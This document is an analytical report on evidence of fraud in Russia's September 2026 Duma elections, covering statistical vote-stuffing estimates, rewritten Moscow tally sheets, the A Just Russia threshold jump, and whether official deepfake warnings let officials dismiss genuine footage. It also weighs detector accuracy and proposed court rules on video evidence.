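Two independent Russian outlets published estimates within two days of the vote. Novaya Gazeta Europe estimated United Russia's real share at 34%. The Insider's *Novaya Gazeta Europe analysis shows Putin’s party would have won only 34%* (2026) sets out the assumptions. Novaya Gazeta Europe treated the votes for all other parties as correct and measured the ratio at the centre of the cloud. It left out Moscow, where many people vote online, and several regions where it suspected that officials had credited United Russia with other parties' votes. The Czech news site Novinky reported that the calculation also gave a lower turnout than the official figure.

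IStories arrived at 35%. In *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated*, Khairutdinov (2026) describes data that the analyst Petr Zhizhin had compiled from the commission's website by the evening of 21 September, when 94% of the count had been entered. Full results were still missing for Bashkortostan, which has 3 million voters, for Leningrad and Smolensk regions, and for the occupied parts of Ukraine apart from Crimea. IStories also left out Moscow and the online votes of 32 other regions. It classed about 18.4 million of the remaining 30 million paper votes for United Russia as suspect.

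The 18.4 million suspect votes and United Russia's 35% share of the honest vote are two ways of stating one result. Without the suspect votes, United Russia has 11.6 million. If that is 35% of the honest vote, the other parties have about 21.5 million. Adding the 18.4 million back gives United Russia 30 million out of 51.5 million, or 58%. The two outlets' estimates are also not independent, because both outlets applied the same method to results from the same website. Their agreement shows that the arithmetic is sound, but both estimates are wrong if the method's assumptions are wrong.

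The 35% covers only paper votes outside Moscow. Officially, United Russia won about 39 million votes nationwide. Subtracting 18.4 million from both that figure and the total number of votes leaves the party with about 42%. Its national share would fall to 35% only if the votes IStories couldn't examine were inflated to a similar degree. They may well have been, but the station results don't show it.

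Other analysts' estimates are lower. Shukshin (2026), in *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed*, gives a range of 9 million to 18 million false votes, which he says is wide because the data are incomplete and the methods differ. Even 9 million would be nearly a quarter of United Russia's official vote, though the party would still have a little over half of the vote without them.

United Russia would have come first without fraud on all of these figures. If it really had 35% and the official votes for the other parties were correct, the Communists would have had about 21%. But fraud may have given United Russia its two-thirds majority, the 300 seats it needs to change the constitution alone. With 35% it would have won about 87 list seats instead of 140, for a total of 296 with its 209 district seats. It would probably have won fewer districts too, since the people who count the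 list votes also count the district votes.

Shpilkin made his own estimate in 2021, putting United Russia's real share at 31–33%, against almost 50% officially, RFE/RL reported. He considered more than 13 million of its votes suspect, almost half of the party's total, according to Euromaidan Press (2021). The 2026 figure is about 5 million higher, even though it leaves out Moscow and online voting.

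Meduza's *Proof that Russia’s 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) compares charts of the 2021 and 2026 results, with the 2026 chart covering 82,124 polling stations, about 85% of the total. In 2021 most stations lay in a cloud where turnout was 35–40% and United Russia had around 30%. By 2026 the cloud was much smaller and thinner, and the comet tail had grown into a dense mass. United Russia's share in the cloud had risen only slightly, to about 35%. If the method is right, the ruling party was a little more popular than five years earlier, despite a war and a weak economy, and the authorities still added far more votes than before. The exclusion of Yabloko may have raised United Russia's honest share, because some of Yabloko's would-be voters probably stayed at home.

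### Where the method can go wrong

Leonid Volkov, who heads political projects at the Anti-Corruption Foundation founded by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, raised the most basic objection. Meduza reported his view that the method works when there is a clear core of honest polling stations and relatively few dishonest ones, and that this was no longer the case by 2026.

Meduza analyzed the 2024 presidential election, which Putin officially won with 87.28% of the vote, and concluded that fraud was too widespread for anyone to estimate the number of stolen votes. The core of ordinary polling stations had disappeared from the chart. It was visible again in 2026, so Volkov's objection makes an estimate less certain but not impossible.

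IStories took its baseline from stations with a turnout of 20–29%, well below the centre of Meduza's cloud, presumably because United Russia's share was already rising with turnout at the centre. Such stations were unusual. Overall turnout was under 40% in only four regions and at least 70% in 19, according to calculations by the political scientist Alexander Kynev, which Meduza cites. The baseline could therefore be wrong in either direction. United Russia's real share was below 35% if ballots were also stuffed at some of these stations, but its real share elsewhere was higher if they were mostly in places where people disliked the party and saw no point in voting.

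The method also can't distinguish a stuffed ballot from a real vote cast under pressure. Suppose nobody stuffs the ballot box at the invented station, but a factory sends 200 workers who would otherwise have stayed at home, and all of them vote for the leading party as instructed. The tally sheet again shows 600 voters and 340 votes for the party, and the analyst again finds 200 suspect votes. A head count from a full recording of the room could show which of the two had happened.

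This matters for 2026 because the authorities worked hard to get people to vote. Meduza's sources said that state companies and public institutions had appointed "mobilisers" to watch over small groups of colleagues. Some of the 18.4 million suspect votes therefore probably came from real people, which makes "suspect" a better word for them than "fabricated".

But mobilisation can't explain the grid visible in Meduza's chart for 2021, which appears because too many polling stations reported round percentages for turnout and vote share. Even voters who were pressed to turn out would not stop arriving at exactly 85%, whereas someone who starts with a target percentage and works backwards to the number of ballots does produce such figures. Very small stations also produce round percentages by chance (with 20 voters, every possible turnout is a multiple of 5%), but they account for few votes.

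Meduza also points out that an anomaly at a polling station can disappear when an observer is present. This is good evidence of fraud, since an observer cannot stop factory workers from voting.

The method gives the wrong number when officials move votes from one party to another. At the same invented station, suppose 400 people vote and officials move 130 of the 260 opposition ballots to the leading party's pile. The sheet shows 270 votes to 130, while turnout stays at 40%, so the dot moves straight up on the chart and not towards the comet tail. From the 130 remaining opposition votes, the formula estimates that the leading party had only 70 real votes. It therefore gives 200 false votes, although officials moved 130. Novaya Gazeta Europe had good reason to leave out regions where it suspected that officials had moved votes this way.

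The calculation relies on the other parties' votes being real, so it has no valid baseline if officials invent the whole tally sheet.

Officials don't seem to have replied to the calculations. Pamfilova's remarks on 25 September dealt with complaints, cyberattacks and security. The critics who addressed the method, such as Volkov and Ivan Shukshin, agree that the fraud was enormous. Shukshin calls Shpilkin his teacher, but he didn't use the method for 2026 because it was designed to detect ballot stuffing and he thought much of the fraud took another form.

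In its analysis of the 2026 results, Meduza distinguishes an anomaly, which is a departure from the pattern analysts expect, from falsification, which is a crime. Only a court can establish that falsification caused an anomaly. Russian courts don't accept statistical arguments and, at least in theory, rely on witnesses.

### Rewritten results in Moscow

Shukshin's own evidence concerns Moscow, which both outlets had left out. He found 73 changes in the city's published results. Each change moved votes from one party to another, and none involved ballot stuffing. He also writes that about one in twenty sets of results there showed signs of manipulation.

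The best-documented example is polling station 2700, in the west of the city. Shukshin said that a member of the local election commission had to "fight" for a copy of the original tally sheet. Meduza's *Election analyst Ivan Shukshin says Moscow precinct results are being rewritten* (2026) compares it with the version in the commission's system:

| Party | Original tally sheet | Final version |
|---|---|---|
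| United Russia | 21.5% | 86.8% |
| Communist Party | 28.2% | 2.5% |
| New People | 29.5% | 2% |

Stuffing alone can't explain these numbers. Extra ballots for United Russia would shrink every other party's share by the same factor. But cutting the Communists from 28.2% to 2.5% would take about 11 times as many total ballots, while cutting New People from 29.5% to 2% would take almost 15 times as many. Someone must have taken votes away from these parties.

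An honest correction is also very unlikely. If a clerk had copied two parties' results into each other's rows, correcting the mistake would only have rearranged the original figures, and no party had anything close to 86.8% on the original sheet.

Shukshin also pointed out that the result went into the GAS Vybory system on the night of 20 September but didn't appear on the commission's website until the afternoon of the 22nd. He said that publishing a tally sheet takes five minutes. A technical problem could cause such a delay, so it is much weaker evidence than the two sets of figures. This was also the first federal election to use a new version of the system, and IStories had reported the day before voting began that the software allowed people to tamper with results.

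The analyst Boris Ovchinnikov thinks fraud in Moscow happened in stages. According to him, officials moved ballots to United Russia's pile during the count, and some then wrote tally sheets that had nothing to do with the ballots. He is certain that virtually all sheets showing turnout above 75–85% but below 100% were of this kind, and cites identical percentages at different stations under the same territorial commission. He says officials could change the numbers again as they entered them into the system.

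All this concerns a minority of Moscow's votes. IStories says about 80% of them were electronic, and that the commission published their results without a breakdown by polling station. Paper ballots had therefore not disappeared from the city, as Ternovoy's account suggests. Without that breakdown, analysts can't apply Shukshin's comparison to the electronic votes.

### How A Just Russia got past 5%

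On the morning of 21 September, with most of the votes counted, A Just Russia was slightly below the 5% it needed for list seats. By midday, the commission had announced that the party was above 5%. Stanislav Andreychuk, former co-chair of Golos, said the party had gained roughly 60,000 votes around that time. According to Meduza, he said "it's just one phone call" and officials then rewrote the number.

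According to an anonymous expert on the Telegram channel Vybory v Detalyakh ("Elections in Detail"), 67,330 votes for the party appeared on the commission's website between 1:29 and 2:29 p.m. At the stations that reported in that hour, the party averaged 14.5%, compared with 4.5% for the Communists and 3.1% for New People. These results brought its national share to 5.06%.

The expert's figures imply that these stations had about 464,000 votes. If the commission had counted around 64 million votes by then, A Just Russia stood at about 4.99% before that hour. At its usual 5%, the party would have received about 23,000 votes from these stations, and its overall share would have barely changed. The jump was about large enough to put the party slightly above the 5% threshold.

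Results arrive region by region, so one possible innocent explanation is that the late batch came from somewhere with a popular local candidate from A Just Russia, which won four districts. But a popular rival would only partly explain why the Communists' result in the batch was a third of their national share and New People's was well under half of theirs. Anyone who saved the station results before and after that hour could identify the stations and check whether A Just Russia had done well there in earlier elections.

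A Just Russia may have needed help because of the ballot stuffing for United Russia. Suppose 30 of the 400 real voters at the invented station choose a small party, giving it 7.5%. After the poll worker adds 200 ballots for the leading party, those 30 votes are only 5% of 600. Meduza concluded that fraud for United Russia had nearly kept A Just Russia out of the Duma.

Saving A Just Russia would have meant fewer seats for United Russia. If A Just Russia had missed the threshold, the other four parties would have shared the 13 seats it won from its list, and United Russia would have received about seven of them. An official who wanted only the largest possible majority for United Russia would therefore have left A Just Russia at 4.99%. This supports Shukshin's view that officials falsified the election to prevent any change in the political landscape that the Kremlin hadn't started itself.

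### What people who took part said

Some of the evidence comes from insiders. A political strategist who works with the Presidential Administration told Meduza that officials had achieved the record turnout by "very dirty means". He thought turnout of just over 50% would have done no harm.

In October The Insider published a local official's account of the election in Voronezh region in *Rig the vote or be shipped off to war* (2026). United Russia officially won 72% there, and only Chechnya, Dagestan, Ingushetia, Tuva and the occupied parts of Ukraine reported a higher share. The official says the authorities dismantled election monitoring the day before the vote, and that the key manipulation took place in the first few days.

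Testimony like this can show how officials carried out a fraud, which a chart can't, but readers have to trust the outlet's judgement of its source. The Voronezh account also covers only one region, so it can't confirm a national total.

### Which evidence a deepfake could affect

Very little of this evidence depends on video. The estimates of 34% and 35%, the 73 changes in Moscow and the jump in A Just Russia's vote all come from numbers that the commission itself published, so they would be the same even if every clip of ballot stuffing posted in September 2026 had been fake.

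The original tally sheet from station 2700 is different because it came from a member of a local commission. Someone could forge a picture of a tally sheet with AI or an ordinary image editor, but other people who attended the count could expose the forgery, especially if they had their own copies. The final result it is compared with is the commission's own, so nobody needs to trust Shukshin for that part.

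A forger could also invent an insider or clone his voice, but in the accounts from Voronezh and the Kremlin, journalists reported what sources had told them. The credibility of those accounts depends on whether the journalists knew who their sources were.

The main exception is a claim from Krasnodar region, in southern Russia. Alexander Safronov, a regional secretary of the Communist Party, said that fraud was widespread there, and the party said it had lost half a million votes in the region. Meduza's *Russia’s Communist Party says half a million votes were ‘stolen’ from it* (2026) reports that cameras at one polling station allegedly caught people swapping ballots overnight, a scene that a deepfake could imitate.

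## Whether warnings about deepfakes make real footage easier to deny

If the Krasnodar recording is genuine, the people in it can still say that AI made it. The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake when audiences know that convincing fakes exist. The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named it in *Deep Fakes* (2019). Their argument runs as follows:

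1. AI can produce realistic video and audio of events that never happened, and the tools will spread to anyone who wants them.
2. As people hear about this, they learn that a convincing recording may be fake.
3. Their scepticism isn't selective, so they can doubt a genuine recording as easily as a forged one.
4. Someone caught on a genuine recording can therefore call it a deepfake, and part of the audience will believe him or at least stop being sure.

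Chesney and Citron conclude that the liar's dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. They add that people welcome an excuse to keep their existing beliefs. They also think authoritarian leaders gain when the public can't agree on facts, because influence then goes to whoever is most prominent.

The first two claims were true of Russia by 2026. The argument then depends on whether warnings make people doubt real footage as well as fakes. If a warning taught people to recognise fakes, they would doubt forged clips more and trust real ones as much as before, so it would not help anyone pass off real footage as fake.

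People can also sincerely mistake genuine footage for a deepfake. In January 2021 some supporters of Donald Trump suggested that a video he had posted himself, in which he conceded the 2020 election, was a deepfake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, uses the term "perceived AI deepfake" for this kind of mistake. Officials can make it too. In 2021 prosecutors in Bucks County, which rebutted the torn-ballots video in 2024, accused a woman of making a deepfake of a teenage cheerleader vaping. They later dropped that claim.

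### The case for warning people early

A forged clip can reach millions before anyone rebuts it, and Russians had only three days to vote. Voters who already know that such forgeries exist may wait for a rebuttal before they share the clip or decide not to vote. Officials also have a selfish reason to warn voters early. If they first mention deepfakes after an embarrassing video appears, the warning sounds like an excuse, even when the video is fake.

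In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested fake scandals about sex, corruption and prejudice on 2,085 people. The fake videos damaged reputations substantially, whereas text-only fakes did not. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage.

The harm from a deepfake is also hard to undo. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* that a deepfake influenced even people who believed a warning about it and knew the video was fake. That is a good reason to keep people from seeing a forgery, but it doesn't show that a general warning would protect them once they had seen it.

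### What politicians gain by crying deepfake

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran the first experiments on whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals fake. They surveyed 15,287 American adults in five studies between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, said something insensitive or embarrassing.

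In four of the studies, some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others read a statement, which the researchers had written, that called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. One version stressed that people can no longer tell what is true. Another blamed the politician's opponents, in order to rally supporters. Two of the studies compared text with video, and the table shows how much each statement raised support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations:

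| Statement | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

Political psychologists call an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the 2021 text group, 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read either denial. The denials even won over some people from the opposing party.

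The liar's dividend may predate AI, though. In a separate study of 2,996 people, politicians gained more from claiming misinformation than from apologising, but not clearly more than from a plain denial. It is also unclear how these claims work. In the one study that asked whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44% to about 35%, but three others found no clear change in belief. A single false claim of misinformation didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence, and in a further experiment a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain.

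Real video was therefore fairly hard to deny in these experiments, probably because people struggled to believe that someone had faked it. But Schiff and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2022, before anyone could generate realistic video of a polling station from a text prompt. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22% to 8% between the two video studies.

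Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) got a different result for video in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they showed people in Germany, mostly students, genuine clips of two American state politicians slurring their words, and told them the politician was allegedly drunk. Half of the 182 participants in the final sample then read a false claim that the video was a deepfake, and half read an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one politician scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other scored 4.07 and 3.01.

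This contradicts the American result less directly than it seems to. Apologizing meant admitting to being drunk at work, which would lower anyone's rating. Grohmann and colleagues had no group that saw the politician stay silent, so the deepfake claim may have helped a lot or may only have done less damage than a confession. They also found that belief in the claim explained only about a sixth of the difference in ratings.

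The participants' opinions of the video itself are more worrying. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), people who read the deepfake claim gave one politician's genuine video an average of 5.21. Even those who read the apology, in which the politician had apparently confessed, gave it an average of 4.09, where 4 meant undecided.

Footage of ballot stuffing is probably easier to deny than either set of videos, because a ceiling camera shows a small, unfamiliar figure leaning over a box, while a politician's face and voice are easy to recognize. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with such footage.

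### Suspicion is not the same as skill

In the experiments on falsely dismissing real evidence as a deepfake, the accused person denied the evidence after people had seen it. Pamfilova instead gave general warnings before any particular clip was in dispute.

In *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues write that such a message can make people better at telling true from false, or more inclined to think that everything is false. They note that some of the most widely used measures against misinformation reduce false beliefs but also increase scepticism.

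Suppose a hypothetical viewer watches 100 election clips, of which 95 are real and five are fake. Before hearing a warning, she believes 80% of the real clips and catches 40% of the fakes, so she judges 78 clips correctly (76 real and two fake). The warning makes her more suspicious. She now believes only 60% of the real clips and catches 60% of the fakes, so she judges 60 correctly (57 real and three fake). The warning has helped her catch one more fake but has also led her to dismiss 19 more real clips.

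In experiments with American voters, general warnings about deepfakes made people more likely to think that real political videos were fake, as Chesney and Citron had feared. The warnings did not make them better at spotting manipulated videos. Official warnings about fake news have likewise led people to disbelieve true headlines.

Warnings alone also seem to do little. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes a test in which participants were told that at least one video in a series was altered. Most still couldn't identify it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are* describes an experiment with over 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. It used altered videos of politicians, including one in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who stormed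 the Capitol. Media-literacy warnings had almost no effect, and fact-checks reduced belief in the fakes but didn't repair the politicians' reputations.

Training that teaches people how to check images can do better than warnings that only tell them to be afraid. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) found that such training raised people's ability to identify deepfake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real ones. The study tested still images, so the gain might be smaller for blurry video from a polling station. Still, the result shows that education about deepfakes doesn't have to produce a liar's dividend.

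By that standard, Pamfilova's remarks were less useful, because in the reported parts of both speeches she told voters that the technology was dangerous but not how to check a clip. Many of her listeners may already have been suspicious. *Практический опыт VisionLabs в области выявления дипфейков* (Deshkina, 2026), a presentation for the Russian facial-recognition company VisionLabs, includes a late-2024 survey of more than 1,600 people by the firms MWS AI and B1. In the survey, 73% failed to recognise a deepfake, but most respondents also took three of six real photographs for deepfakes, and more than 80% were wrong about one of them.

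### The allegations of September 2026

The commission had several chances to blame AI during and after the vote. Four cases show how officials responded:

| Place | Allegation | How it came to light | Pamfilova's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mari El, station 343 | Ballot stuffing | Communist Party representatives caught it through video surveillance | Called it outrageous | Confirmed |
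| Crimea, station 1138 | Ballot stuffing after the station closed on 18 September | A report on social media two days later | Promised the toughest measures | Confirmed |
| Komi | Ballot stuffing | Officials were checking about 50 ballots with marks already on them | Said it might be a provocation | Unresolved |
| Krasnodar region | People swapping ballots overnight | The Communist Party said cameras had caught it | None known | Unresolved |

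Officials are not known to have called any of these AI-made, and the commission is not known to have dismissed a specific genuine clip from this election as a deepfake. Someone at a local commission may have done so without attracting national attention.

The Mari El case, at station 343 in the village of Azanovo, is the most revealing because the evidence came from the kind of system Pamfilova had said intruders could tamper with. Vesti reported that Pamfilova called the incident brazen, irresponsible and brainless, and said those involved had colluded and expected someone to cover for them. Parlamentskaya Gazeta reported her view that they felt they could act with complete impunity.

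Anyone at the station who wanted to deny the footage could have cited Pamfilova's speech from three days earlier. Her warning about live substitution applied to video from the surveillance system, which the party had used. A warning about fake clips on Telegram would have helped them less. Pamfilova did not use this excuse, and officials annulled the ballots.

Pamfilova's response to the alleged ballot stuffing in Crimea changed in a similar way. On the evening of 20 September, Vesti reported that she called it not typical of the region. By the next day she was treating it as fact, saying that the people responsible in both Crimea and Mari El had lost their posts and that the ballots were invalid, according to Vesti.

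She was less accommodating about Komi. BFM.ru's *«Полная безответственность и безмозглость»* (2026) reported on 19 September that officials were checking the marked ballots, and the next day Lenta.ru reported that she had suggested an incident in Komi may have been a provocation. The reports probably concern the same incident, which was not one of the two cases of ballot stuffing she confirmed on 21 September.

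Calling something a provocation is a stronger defence than calling it a deepfake. The official can accept that someone put ballots in the box and say that an enemy sent them. Even a perfect recording can't refute that, because it shows what the person did but not who asked them to. This defence also resembles the statement blaming opponents, the only one that worked against video in the American experiments. Pamfilova may be right about Komi, since someone could plant 50 ballots to discredit the election, but she was able to cast doubt on the allegation without blaming AI.

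### Effect and intent

A sincere warning can help liars. Pamfilova may have been rightly worried about hackers, but a poll worker in another region could still repeat her words to dismiss genuine footage as fake. Conversely, an official might warn about deepfakes to make voters distrust videos of fraud, but the voters might believe the videos anyway.

Pamfilova's acceptance of the Mari El footage is weak evidence against the idea that she planned to dismiss such videos as deepfakes. Admitting to fraud at one village polling station did her little harm, and she even used the two confirmed cases as evidence that the system was transparent. Footage that threatened the national result, or a large number of clips from one region, would have been a better test.

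The intent behind Dialog's DiCaprio clip is easier to infer, because the clip advised viewers to rely only on official sources. Voters who followed that advice would disregard a genuine video of fraud until the officials it embarrassed confirmed it. Nobody has shown that Pamfilova coordinated her remarks with Dialog, so the clip isn't evidence of her intent.

The effect on Russian voters is unknown, but researchers could measure it. They could show half of a random sample the report of Pamfilova's warning and the other half an unrelated news item, then show everyone the same mix of real and fake polling-station clips. If the first group rejected more fakes but believed the real clips just as often, the warning worked as intended. If it rejected more of both, as in the American experiments, the warning made it easier for people caught on camera to dismiss real footage as fake.

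Until someone does this, the relative number of real and fake clips is the best guide. Earlier Russian elections produced hundreds of genuine videos of fraud, while nobody has publicly identified a convincing AI video of a Russian polling station. A clip of ballot stuffing that circulated in September 2026 was therefore probably more likely to show a real event than to be an AI forgery, though it could also have been old footage with a new caption. When real clips outnumber fakes, general suspicion does more harm than good.

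### How to check a disputed clip

Suppose a clip appears on Telegram that seems to show a woman adding 50 ballots to the box at a named polling station at 4 p.m. Several kinds of evidence could show whether it happened:

- **The original file.** A phone stores the time, the device and sometimes the location with each video, and the original is sharper than a copy that a messaging app has compressed. These details are easy to edit, so they help most when an expert can also examine the phone.
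- **The station's own recording.** If the room had a camera, its footage of the same minute should show the same woman from a different angle. If she was sitting at her desk at 4 p.m., the clip is false, whether its maker used AI, actors or an old video.
- **Witnesses.** Observers and poll workers can say whether the room looked like that and whether they recognise the woman. People who work for the local administration may have reason to keep quiet.
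- **The tally sheet and the ballots.** If officials handed out 400 ballots and found 450 in the box, something went wrong. Matching numbers prove less, because whoever added the ballots could also have signed for 50 voters who never came.
- **A detector.** Software can estimate whether AI made the clip, but not whether the event happened.

The recording is the most useful because it can answer the question on its own. It works best if the camera signed its video.

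### Ninety fakes and 495 real clips

When fakes are rare, deepfake detectors are much less informative than one would expect from their accuracy figures. They are tempting because anyone can run one without needing anything from the commission.

Suppose people post 10,000 clips from polling stations, 100 of them fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of real clips. It would flag 90 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real clips, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged clips would be fake. It would also miss ten fakes, and their makers could then describe them as verified.

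VisionLabs reports better figures. In May 2026, Deshkina presented its detector to an interdepartmental working group on the unlawful use of deepfakes and gave its accuracy as between 96% and 99.7%. A detector that was right 99% of the time about both real and fake clips would flag 99 fakes and 99 real clips in the same example, so half of the people it implicated would still have posted genuine footage.

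The accuracy figures come from the company that sells the software, not from an independent test. The software would probably be less accurate on polling-station video. VisionLabs built it for faces, and its customers include banks that want to verify a caller's identity on a video call. One face fills the screen in such a call, but rarely in polling-station video. Reposting a clip several times also destroys fine detail that a detector relies on.

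A dishonest official could also run an embarrassing real clip through several detectors and cite any that flagged it as fake. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 5% of real clips and made their mistakes independently, about 23% of real clips, or more than 2,200 of the 9,900, would be flagged by at least one. Real detectors share some weaknesses, so the number would be lower.

The station's own recording would settle most of these cases, which gives the commission and Rostelecom a great deal of power, because they control the recordings in Russia. The commission can publish the real footage to expose a forger, but if a clip is genuine, it can call the clip suspicious and publish nothing. This control makes it much easier for officials to dismiss real footage as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

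The public can still learn something when the commission doesn't publish its own recording to answer a clip. In a hypothetical set of 200 clips, half of them fake, the commission might publish its recording for 90% of the fakes but only 20% of the real clips. It would then leave ten fakes and 80 real clips unanswered, so an unanswered clip would have an 89% chance of being genuine. This reasoning fails for stations without a camera and for clips that don't identify the station. But voters have good reason to doubt an official who calls a clip a deepfake and won't show the matching footage.

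### Disputed video in Russian courts

Long before deepfakes became common, Russian courts often refused to overturn election results on the basis of video. Generative AI gives them another reason to refuse. In *Технология «дипфейк»*, Stepanov and Basangov (2026), who work at a legal research institute under the Russian government, describe the liar's dividend as a problem for the courts. A defendant can call any genuine recording a deepfake, and the other side will struggle to refute the claim because Russian forensic experts have no approved method for detecting deepfakes.

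Russian judges ask whether evidence is relevant, lawfully obtained and reliable. Stepanov and Basangov argue that a good deepfake can pass all three tests. A forger can design it to fit the dispute, and investigators can seize it by the correct procedure. An expert then looks for traces of editing, but a fully generated video has no original to edit. The expert can report only that the examination found no signs of alteration, which doesn't mean the scene was real.

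They propose that courts also ask where a recording came from. The party presenting it would have to document which device made it, when, and who stored and transferred it, and provide a hash to show that the file had not changed. Without this documentation, the court would presume that AI might have generated the file and could not rely on it without other evidence. The judge could still admit the file and decide how much weight to give it. None of this is law yet, but they expect courts to stop accepting undocumented recordings within five to seven years.

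The proposal makes sense for a forged loan agreement or a cloned voice in a divorce case, but it could be very unfair in an election dispute. An observer who filmed ballot stuffing on her phone might still have the original. A voter who downloaded the clip from Telegram would have no record of its origin, so the court would presume it was artificial. The commission, which is the party under suspicion, could document its own recording from camera to archive and would then hold the only video that met the standard.

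Stepanov and Basangov's account of Russian law contains a possible answer, though they don't apply it to elections. In some bankruptcy cases, one creditor suspects another's claim is bogus but can't see the documents behind it. Under a 2014 ruling, the first creditor only has to raise serious doubts. The other then has to refute them, which should be easy because he holds all the paperwork.

A court could treat election video in the same way. A voter or party would have to present a clip that identified the station and time, along with some supporting evidence, such as a witness. The commission would then have to produce its own recording of that minute, and if it refused, the judge could count the refusal against it. This would protect the commission from forgeries at least as well as presuming the clip was artificial, because the commission could expose a fake by showing its own recording.

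The court would have to act before the file was deleted. If Rostelecom keeps recordings for three months after the official result, as officials in Tyumen said, it could delete the September 2026 footage in late December.
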